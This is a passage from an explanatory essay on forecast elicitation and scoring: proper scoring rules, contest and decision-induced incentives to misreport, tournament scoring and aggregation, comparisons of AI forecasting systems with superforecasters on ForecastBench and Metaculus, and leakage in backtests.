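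Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen contributed to the errors. It displayed the true chance in small type and the winning chances prominently. Participants there answered with a slider, which makes exact answers harder, while the Ohio participants typed a number. But the two studies also differed in their instructions, illustrations and payment scale, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

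The Ohio team also tried a lottery version of the improper rule from the earlier snow example, under which 100% is the best report for any belief above one half. Even so, 89.8% of individuals reported 60% for the jar. People may simply give the answer they know, so high rates of truthful answers on easy questions do not show that a proper rule caused them. Experience can change this behavior. Healy cites a 1989 study by Nelson and Bessler in which reports under a proper and an improper rule were similar at first but diverged in later rounds.

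Healy and Kagel recommend another payment method, the price list. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant chooses the row at which to switch from the event to the lottery, and the experimenter picks one row at random and pays according to the participant's choice in that row. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely but switches at 70% has chosen the worse option in the rows between. Participants only have to prefer the better option in each row, so they don't need to combine two chances.

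The price list is equivalent to the earlier mixture of decisions. Each row is a decision with its own threshold, and the probability of picking a row is the weight on that threshold. If the rows are equally likely, misreporting reduces the chance of winning by half as much as it does under the binarized rule. For example, switching at 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by about half a percentage point.

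### Paid and unpaid questions online

Payment may not be worth the trouble if people mostly report what they believe anyway. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) reviewed the field and concluded that simply asking people seems to work as well as complex payment schemes. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an early online test, found no difference in average accuracy, although people who received a flat fee gave the most answers of exactly 50%.

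Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that payment could make answers less accurate. They compared unpaid questions with two paid methods, the binarized rule and a random-price method similar to the price list. Both paid methods took more time and effort. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than the unpaid questions, even among people who were good with probabilities. The random-price method reduced accuracy by less, and people who were good with probabilities were less affected.

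These experiments mostly gave people the information needed to work out the right answer. They are weaker evidence about forecasting, where a person may have to spend hours gathering evidence before having a belief worth reporting, and where payment might encourage that work. The two sides largely agree on how to present a proper score. Healy and Kagel would explain the method in the instructions, say that honesty gives the best expected earnings, and leave the payoff numbers off the answer screen. In the Pittsburgh experiment, adding a verbal description to the same assurance produced little more false reporting than the assurance alone.

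### Prizes for the best score

Many contests give a prize only to the forecaster with the best score. Suppose 100 contestants forecast ten independent events and all believe each event has a 90% chance. Ninety-nine of them report 90% for every event, and one reports 100%. The exaggerator has a worse expected Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.09 for the others. But there is about a 35% chance that all ten events happen, in which case the exaggerator wins outright. By reporting honestly, that contestant would tie with everyone else and have a 1% chance of winning a random draw for the prize.

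Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that, under strictly proper scores, two forecasters who care about beating each other should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Suppose both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If one reports 70%, the other can report 71% and win whenever the event happens. The first then has a reason to report 72%, and this continues until both report 100%. Forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs will therefore look overconfident in such a contest. A reader can correct for the exaggeration only if they know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

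The simplest remedy is to pay every contestant according to their own score. If there can be only one prize, a lottery can restore honesty in the same way as the binarized rule. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed such a design in 2018. With n contestants, each scored as one minus the Brier score, a contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

The contestants' chances of winning always add up to one. A contestant's report can't change the others' scores, so contestants can improve their chances only by improving their own expected scores. Suppose a contestant who believes an event is 70% likely faces a single rival who reports 50%. Reporting 70% gives the contestant a 52% chance of winning, while reporting 100% gives 47.5%.

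The drawback is that skill has little effect in a large field. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 who are completely wrong has only a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also proposed holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy provided that learning about one question would not change a contestant's beliefs about the others. That condition may fail for questions about the same war or election.

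Frongillo, Waggoner and two colleagues later showed that this design needs a number of questions roughly proportional to n log n to pick a near-best forecaster reliably. They found another randomised design that needs only about log n questions for a given accuracy, but honest reporting is then only approximately optimal for the forecasters.

### Forecasts that decide whether an outcome is seen

A proper score can also fail with a single forecaster who is indifferent to risk, if the report affects whether the outcome is observed. Suppose an inspector estimates the chance that a machine will fail, and the manager shuts the machine down if the report is above 10%. The inspector receives a Brier penalty if the machine keeps running, but no penalty if the manager shuts it down, because nobody then learns whether it would have failed.

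An inspector who believes the risk is 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting it honestly. Reporting 11% removes the penalty, so the inspector has an incentive to exaggerate. If the inspector instead earns one point minus the Brier score for each scored forecast and nothing for the rest, the incentive changes. An inspector who believes the risk is 40% earns nothing by reporting that honestly, but expects 0.67 points from reporting 10% and keeping the machine running. Adding a constant to a proper score normally has no effect on honesty, but here it replaces an incentive to overstate the risk with an incentive to understate it.

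Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved a general condition for avoiding such manipulation. An honest forecaster's expected score must be a convex function of their beliefs, as in the earlier tangent-line drawing, and must not depend on reports about options that have no chance of being chosen. In the original scheme, the inspector's expected score jumps when the report crosses 10%, which violates the condition.

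Giving the inspector a fixed penalty of 0.09 for every shutdown removes the jump, because 0.09 is the expected Brier penalty for an honest report of 10%. An inspector who believes the risk is 5% then prefers to report it honestly, with an expected penalty of 0.0475, than to cause a shutdown. One who believes the risk is 40% prefers the shutdown, because reporting 10% would carry an expected penalty of 0.33. But every report above 10% now receives the same penalty, so the inspector has no reason to distinguish a risk of 12% from one of 90%.

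A similar problem arises when a manager uses forecasts to choose between projects. Suppose a forecaster believes that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. The manager picks the project with the higher reported chance and scores only the forecast for that project. If the forecaster reports honestly, the manager picks A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the manager picks B, so the false forecast for A is never scored, and the expected penalty is only 0.09 because B's failure is easier to predict.

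Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this decision rule in 2010. According to Chen and Kash, they found a score that makes the forecaster want the manager to pick the better project. It amounts to one point if the chosen project succeeds, minus the Brier penalty whether or not it succeeds. An honest forecaster who gives the chosen project a probability p of success then expects p² points, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The forecaster also has a strict incentive to report the chosen project's probability accurately, but not the rejected one's. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can be strictly proper for all the reports if the reports fully determine the manager's choice.

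### Randomising the decision

Chen and Kash showed that a strictly proper score does exist if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecaster reports. Suppose the manager picks the project with the higher reported chance 98% of the time and the other project 2% of the time, then divides the Brier penalty for the chosen project by the probability of choosing it. A penalty on the less promising project is multiplied by 50 but applies only one time in 50. On average, the forecaster therefore receives the full penalty on both forecasts and gains nothing by steering the decision.

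In the example, honest reports have an expected total penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0% for A raises it to 0.69, even though the manager then picks B almost every time.

This remedy requires the manager to carry out the less promising project from time to time, which may be acceptable for an advertising campaign but not for a machine whose failure could kill someone. Reducing the chance of choosing that project to one in a million would limit the danger, but the corresponding penalties would be a million times larger, and few forecasters could pay them. A risk-averse forecaster would also dislike such rare, enormous penalties.

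Randomisation alone does not ensure honest reports when several people forecast in turn and each is rewarded for the improvement in score over the previous report, as in some prediction markets. Chen and Kash give an example with two options whose displayed success probabilities, 80% and 70%, are already correct. The manager chooses each option with a probability proportional to its displayed chance. Under a score that would be strictly proper for a single forecaster, the next trader does best by changing both numbers to 75%, so the reports no longer show which option is more likely to succeed.

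The problem also exists without randomisation. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, the market gives two options success chances of 80% and 30%, and a trader believes the second figure should be 75%. Correcting it honestly earns nothing, because the manager still chooses the first option. Reporting 81% makes the manager choose the second and gives the trader an expected profit of about 0.20 points. Chen and Kash report that every score can be manipulated similarly when the manager always takes the option with the highest displayed chance. Both problems disappear if every option always has some chance of being chosen and the manager divides each payment by the probability of choosing the option that was chosen. The expected scores of the new and old reports then don't depend on how likely the manager is to choose each option. Chen, Kash and two co-authors developed markets of this kind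 later in 2011.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasters can bring about what they predict. Chen and Kash mention employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay the launch. An employee who reports a 90% chance of a late launch receives a Brier score of 0.01 if the launch is late and 0.81 if it is on time.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a forecast p of a bank run frightens depositors, so that the actual chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. The only honest forecast is 25%, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of 0% calms depositors, and the chance of a run falls to 10%. That forecast is wrong by 10 points, but its expected Brier score is 0.10, the best available, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

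Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues examined such cases in 2023. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome, as 25% is here. They showed that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, and in their simulations the errors often exceeded 5 to 10%. For yes/no questions, they proved that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is limited, but no rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes.

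The earlier drawing shows how such a rule works. If f(p) is the chance of the event after a forecast of p, the expected score is the tangent's height at f(p), which is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Where this is highest, unless the best report is 0% or 100%,

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

The error is small when the curve bends sharply compared with its slope. For G(p) = e^(−Kp), the size of the error is f′(p)/K. In the bank example, the report is 10% and the actual chance is 16% when K = 10, while the report is 23.5% and the actual chance is 24.1% when K = 100. But with K = 100, the weight on a threshold of 25% is about 70 billion times smaller than the weight at zero, so payments would barely change when someone misreported a probability near 25%.

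Keeping the forecast secret until settlement stops it from influencing the outcome, but a secret forecast can't warn anyone. Publishing it can also leave more than one honest answer. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to, a published forecast of a 1% chance of a bank run might be accurate, but so might a forecast of 99%, and the Brier score would rate them equally.

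## How forecasting tournaments elicit, score and combine probabilities

Forecasting tournament organisers have to deal with forecasts that change from day to day, entrants who skip questions, and questions of unequal difficulty. They usually also want to combine the individual forecasts into one.

### From wording to settlement

In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a tournament for automated forecasters, or bots. One question was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" The question concerns the AI company's status on that day only, so a designation made in March and withdrawn in April would not count. Entrants also received background information, settlement criteria and fine print. The question settled as Yes.

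Even carefully worded questions sometimes have to be cancelled. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the platform cancelled 30 of that season's 327 questions. Other questions are clear but take too long to settle, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (covered in a later section) about dangers as far off as 2100.

The mix of outcomes also affects scores. About two thirds of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament settled as No. Someone who knew only this could report a 33% chance of Yes every time and get a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%.

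Metaculus kept each question open to the bots for an hour and a half and scored the forecast in place when the question closed. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a much longer tournament, the intelligence-sponsored one that supplied the forecasts for the earlier rounding study. Questions in that tournament often stayed open for months, and forecasters could revise their answers whenever they liked.

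### Scoring forecasts that change

Suppose the Anthropic question had stayed open for ten days. Dana reports 40% for the first five days and 80% for the last five. Eli waits until the ninth day and reports 90%. A common score for such forecasts is the time-averaged Brier score,

(1/T) × Σ (p_t − outcome)²,

where p_t is the forecast on day t and T is the number of days scored. Dana's average is 0.20. If Eli's average starts with his first forecast, it is 0.01, mostly because he skipped the days when the question was hard.

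Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that the Good Judgment Project picked its best forecasters with a score that people could improve by waiting in this way. A few later studies used the mean daily Brier score, which fills in the days before a person's first forecast with the group's average forecast. If the group averaged 40% for five days and 70% for the next three, Eli's score becomes 0.21, slightly worse than Dana's. But waiting still helps anyone who would have done worse than the group on the early days.

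Schuler and colleagues recommend giving later days more weight, because forecasting usually gets easier as information accumulates, so a late error is a worse sign of a forecaster's skill. If the weights rise steadily from 1 on the first day to 10 on the last, Dana's score is 0.13. This weighting may help identify skill, but someone who needs early warning of a crisis would want more weight on the early days.

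Averaging over time can also make a proper score improper if the event ends the question early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event will happen tonight, and otherwise it can't happen at all, although the question stays open for ten days. If the event happens, today's forecast is the only one scored and determines the whole average. If it doesn't, today's forecast counts for a tenth of the average, and the forecaster can report 0% on the other nine days. The best report today is then

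0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%,

although the forecaster believes 10%. This is the same problem as multiplying the Brier score whenever a disaster occurs. Dividing by the planned ten days in both cases, and adding no penalty for days after the event, makes 10% the best report again.

### Skipped questions and unequal difficulty

*An IRT forecasting model* notes that a plain average of Brier scores depends on which questions people choose to answer. Someone who answers only easy questions can get a better average than a more skilful forecaster who answers everything.

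Metaculus uses several scores based on the log score. Its baseline score for a yes/no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A report of 50% always earns 0 and a certain, correct report would earn 100. A report of 70% earns 49 if the event happens and −74 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects about 12 points. An honest forecaster with accurate beliefs never expects to lose points by answering, since the expected score is lowest, at zero, when the belief is 50%.

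The peer score compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the others).

Suppose three people give the Anthropic question probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%. Since it settled as Yes, their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. Reporting honestly still gives the best expected score, because a forecaster's own report doesn't affect the amount subtracted. However, prizes for finishing first can distort reports, as the previous section explained.

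ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score minus an estimate of the question's difficulty. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two ways of estimating difficulty. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own forecast. Suppose the market's forecast for an event was 90%, an entrant's was 80%, and the event didn't happen. The difficulty is 0.81 and the entrant's Brier score is 0.64, so the adjusted score is −0.17. A negative score means the entrant did better than the market. For questions generated from data series, a statistical model separates each question's difficulty from the skill of the entrants who answered it.

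The table shows how the scores handle gaps and difficulty.

| Score | Skipped days or questions | Unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged Brier | Left out of the average | No correction |
| Mean daily Brier | Late starters get the group's average forecast | No correction between questions |
| Metaculus baseline | Count as 0, the score for reporting 50% | No correction |
| Metaculus peer | Count as 0, the score for average accuracy | Compares people on the same question |
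| ForecastBench adjusted Brier | Filled in with 50%; models must answer 95% | Subtracts estimated difficulty |

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores. A bot that skips a question therefore misses out on points if it would have done better than average and avoids losing points if it would have done worse. Peer scores also depend on the competition, so a score of 15 against weak bots does not show the same skill as a score of 15 against experienced forecasters.

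ForecastBench now presents its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100% × (1 − √Brier score).

Always reporting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. An average Brier score of 0.086 corresponds to an index of about 71%, which does not mean that 71% of the forecasts were right.

Kučinskas and colleagues described the Index as strictly proper, but a reader objected that taking a square root can remove this property, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, the Index is one minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, as an earlier section showed. That incentive nearly disappears when the organisers average Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the root, because one forecast then barely changes the root. The Index also ranks entrants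 in the same order as the scores it is calculated from.

### Averaging and extremizing

Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores average 0.117, but their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts. This holds whatever the outcome, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. It can still score worse than the best individual, as it does here.

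Organisers can improve on a plain average by dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. For yes/no questions, Metaculus takes the median forecast, which limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts.

An average has another weakness that better forecasters cannot fix. Suppose two analysts start from a 50% chance of an event. Each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds:

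(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of 84%.

The two reports average only 70%. Each analyst reported correctly given what they knew, but neither knew what the other had found.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. One common formula multiplies its log-odds by a constant *a* greater than 1, which turns a probability p into

pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, which is right for the two analysts. If they had read the same article, 70% would already be right, and *a* should be 1. Real crowds usually fall between these cases because their members share some of their information. The formula is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/*a*, so organisers can fit *a* in the same way, on settled questions.

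In 2014, Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave a second reason for extremizing. If someone's true belief is 98%, careless errors can push the report much further down than up, so averaging many noisy reports gives a number too close to 50%. Using the median largely avoids this problem, but not the problem of information being scattered among forecasters.

This is why a crowd's forecast can be underconfident even if its members are overconfident. The earlier rounding experiment suggested that many individual forecasts in the Good Judgment data were too extreme, but that does not mean their average was too extreme.

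Extremizing works badly when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two analysts with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 27/7, so together they raise the probability to 62%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 lowers the average from 30% to 16%, because the formula moves any probability below 50% closer to zero. An organiser who knows the base rate can avoid this by pushing forecasts away from that rate rather than away from 50%.

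### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The Good Judgment Project competed against four other university-based teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat those of the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The sponsor dropped the other teams after two years.

The Project also randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and collaboration. In the first year, some received training in probability, others learned to think through scenarios, and others had no training. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some discussed questions in teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that probability training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination.

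| Intervention | Reported improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability training lasting under an hour | 6–11% in each of four years |
| Working in a team | 23% on average |
| Joining an elite team after a top score | About 50% |

The training figure comes from a 2016 analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues, who compared the Brier scores of trained and untrained forecasters. The training taught people to look for base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. The other two figures are from *Superforecasting*.

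The elite teams brought together each year's superforecasters. Their lead grew the following year, and about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. If their high scores had been mainly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average.

The figure for elite teams is nevertheless weaker evidence than the other two. The Project chose the members by their scores instead of randomly assigning some top forecasters to elite teams and leaving others to work alone. Recognition and extra effort may therefore explain part of the improvement. The figure for ordinary teams comes from random assignment, but team members could borrow one another's information. Their better individual scores therefore do not show that combining forecasts from a team works better than combining forecasts from the same number of people working alone.

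Schuler and colleagues reanalysed the tournament, using 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. They concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight under their proposed definition, which gives more weight to later accuracy. The original results gave every day the same weight, so the reanalysis does not contradict them. But it remains unclear how much of the benefit was left near the end of a question, when good information was easier to find.

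The Project also compared its polls with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported on an experiment covering 261 events that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to polls or markets. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the markets after the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by their records and recalibrated the result. This advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

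### Language models reach the superforecasters' scores

ForecastBench tests language models on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half of its questions come from markets and forecasting platforms, and half are generated from data series such as share prices and counts of conflict events. When the Brier Index was introduced in early 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the two best AI systems scored 67.9%. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the past trend in a straight line and estimated that AI systems would match the superforecasters around May 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

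Parity came near the early end of that range. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

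For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not answered the questions given to newer systems. It therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the Institute says becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

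In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, compares the result to a race that the humans left two years earlier. It also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. Developers now know which data series the questions come from and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time.

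The company also argues that many questions suit machines. Even some market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, can be answered largely from data. Its clients, by contrast, tend to ask about new situations with little data, and they often want a range of possible outcomes instead of a single yes/no probability. This is a good reason not to apply the result to every kind of forecasting, but it doesn't change the result on the questions in ForecastBench.

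Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races the day before the election, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters led whichever candidate won there. The 16 races are not independent tests, because a national swing or polling error can affect all of them. The comparison also did not include an AI system.

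### How much is the market's work?

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants receive the market's forecast along with each market question, so they can score well by repeating that forecast. Good Judgment cites the Institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants with at least 50 settled market questions each. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being reliably better. Each beat the market by about 0.02 on the Brier score, a difference that was statistically significant before the correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others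 had already singled them out.

The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the entrants. Dominus describes a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but ForecastBench measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). An entrant who copied the older price would therefore have appeared to lose to the market. On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than the estimated score for copying the older price.

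Models without special forecasting systems do much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without it. On market questions, their median Brier Index was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, barely above the 50% a forecaster would score by always reporting a probability of 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71%.

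These results are compatible with parity between AI systems and superforecasters, since both could be equally accurate and still find the market hard to beat. About half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 2% chance and the market prices it at 2%, a forecaster cannot expect to improve on that price.

Dominus also found that the Index is not comparable across dates. ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of the market questions in its pool before converting an adjusted score into an index. As the pool became harder, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

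A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still add information to it. Suppose the market's forecast is 60% for every event in a set. Half of the events actually have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance. A model's forecasts are 90% for the first group and 30% for the second.

| Forecast | First group | Second group | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
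| Model | 90% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Two thirds market, one third model | 70% | 50% | 0.23 |

The model is far too confident but knows which group is which. The blend uses that knowledge and reduces the exaggeration.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 settled questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but blending four models with those forecasts lowered the forecasts' score by 3.35%. The models contributed more when a market had few participants. Their contribution roughly halved if they saw the existing forecast first, so an organiser who plans to blend forecasts should ask for the model's answer before showing it the existing forecast. The models were open-weight and had no web access, and the questions were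 about past events, so the gain could be different for current systems on live questions.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's analysis of 25 ForecastBench rounds, was more pessimistic about how much information models add to the price in heavily traded markets. Both findings may be right if the price already reflects most of a model's information when trading is heavy but not when it is light.

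### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus compares bots and people on the same new questions, so it doesn't need to adjust for differences in difficulty. Its professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, have three days to forecast each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' answers. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions and a team of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

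For a yes/no question that settles as Yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's forecast/professional team's forecast).

If the bots report 80% and the professionals 90%, the bots score −12 when the answer is Yes and +69 when it is No. A negative average means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
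| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus's results up to mid-2025 showed no sign that the bots were catching up. A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the −0.26 gap. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance, so the clear improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

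These results weaken two of Good Judgment's objections. Metaculus's professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and could share information, which the superforecasters on ForecastBench mostly could not do. The company also said in July 2026 that Metaculus's professionals had won every comparison by a large margin, which the spring and summer results no longer support. However, Metaculus's questions settle within months, and three days leave little time for the long process of updating that the Good Judgment Project studied.

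The best individual forecasters are still people. When Wilson ranked professionals and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bot team's score depends on careful selection of its members. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. A median weights every member equally, so the harm from adding many weak bots can exceed the benefit of a larger group.

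Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's main public tournament. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot led the summer 2026 Cup on August 20 and that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since worked with a company that makes forecasting bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He considers it an open problem whether this extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

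### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often test a model on past events as if they had not happened yet. Such a backtest is misleading if information about the outcome leaks into the forecast.

Leakage on even a few questions can noticeably improve a system's score. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.103 on 100 questions and gave 90% to two events that did not happen. If leaked information changed those two forecasts to 0%, the average would fall to 0.087, enough to close nearly all of the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026.

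A model's training data may already contain the outcome of a forecasting question. Developers can limit tests to questions dated after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForecastBench-Sim* that stated cutoffs cannot rule out leakage in a competitive benchmark. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not replace testing it on events it could not have learned about.

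Web searches can also leak information. A page with an old address may have new text, and an old article may appear next to a list of recent headlines. Even a search restricted to old pages can hint at the outcome through its ranking, because pages that became important after the event may rise to the top. Question writers can leak information too, because if they start from articles that report outcomes, they will tend to ask about things that happened.

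Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a backtest called FABench to reduce these problems. Its 287 questions are posed as of July 1, 2026. Models can search both an archive of pages captured before that date and live web pages that another language model has screened. The screening model does not see the question or its answer. If it did, it might remove a legitimate forecast because the forecast turned out to be right.

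The screening model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more thorough review of 3,087 pages found later information in 14 that the model had let through. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. But models without search tools scored at most 55% on the Brier Index, which suggests that few had memorized the answers.

With search, the leading models scored 57–58%. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best three scored slightly above the market's forecast, which they were not shown. This is better evidence of independent forecasting than a similar score on ForecastBench, but 54 questions are too few to establish a small lead over the market. How much a model researched mattered more than what it already knew. Models that read more pages gained more from searching. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, gained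 little because it read less than one page per question.

Lee and colleagues avoid leakage altogether by asking about simulated worlds. They pause a city-building game, give a model a report on the city, and replay the game from that point 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which an event happens closely estimates its true probability, so they can check even a forecast of 1% without collecting thousands of separate questions.

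On 940 questions about events that occurred in at most 5% of the replays, all 24 models overestimated the risk. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. Part of the error comes from selecting only rare events. When the true probability is 1%, a forecast can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99, so even random errors raise the average. Sixteen of the models still did better than a base rate taken from other simulated cities, but none did better than reporting 5% every time.

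## Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are predictions about text, not about facts. If a model gives "George" a 72% chance of being the first word of its reply to "Who wrote the novel *Silas Marner*?", that doesn't mean the reply has a 72% chance of being true. Any number drawn from a model is therefore only a score for how strongly the model favors an answer, until someone has checked it against answers known to be right or wrong.

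### Four strength scores

Researchers have four main ways to get such a score. The table shows, with invented numbers, what each might return for a small model that answers "George Eliot".

| Score | How it arises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "George" has 72% and "Eliot" then has 98% | 71% |
| Stated number | The model writes "95%" when asked how likely its answer is to be right | 95% |
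| Agreement | 8 of 10 repeated answers name the same author | 80% |
| Linear probe | A fitted formula converts the model's internal activations into a number | 66% |

Eliot did write the novel, but one correct answer cannot show which of the four numbers was best.

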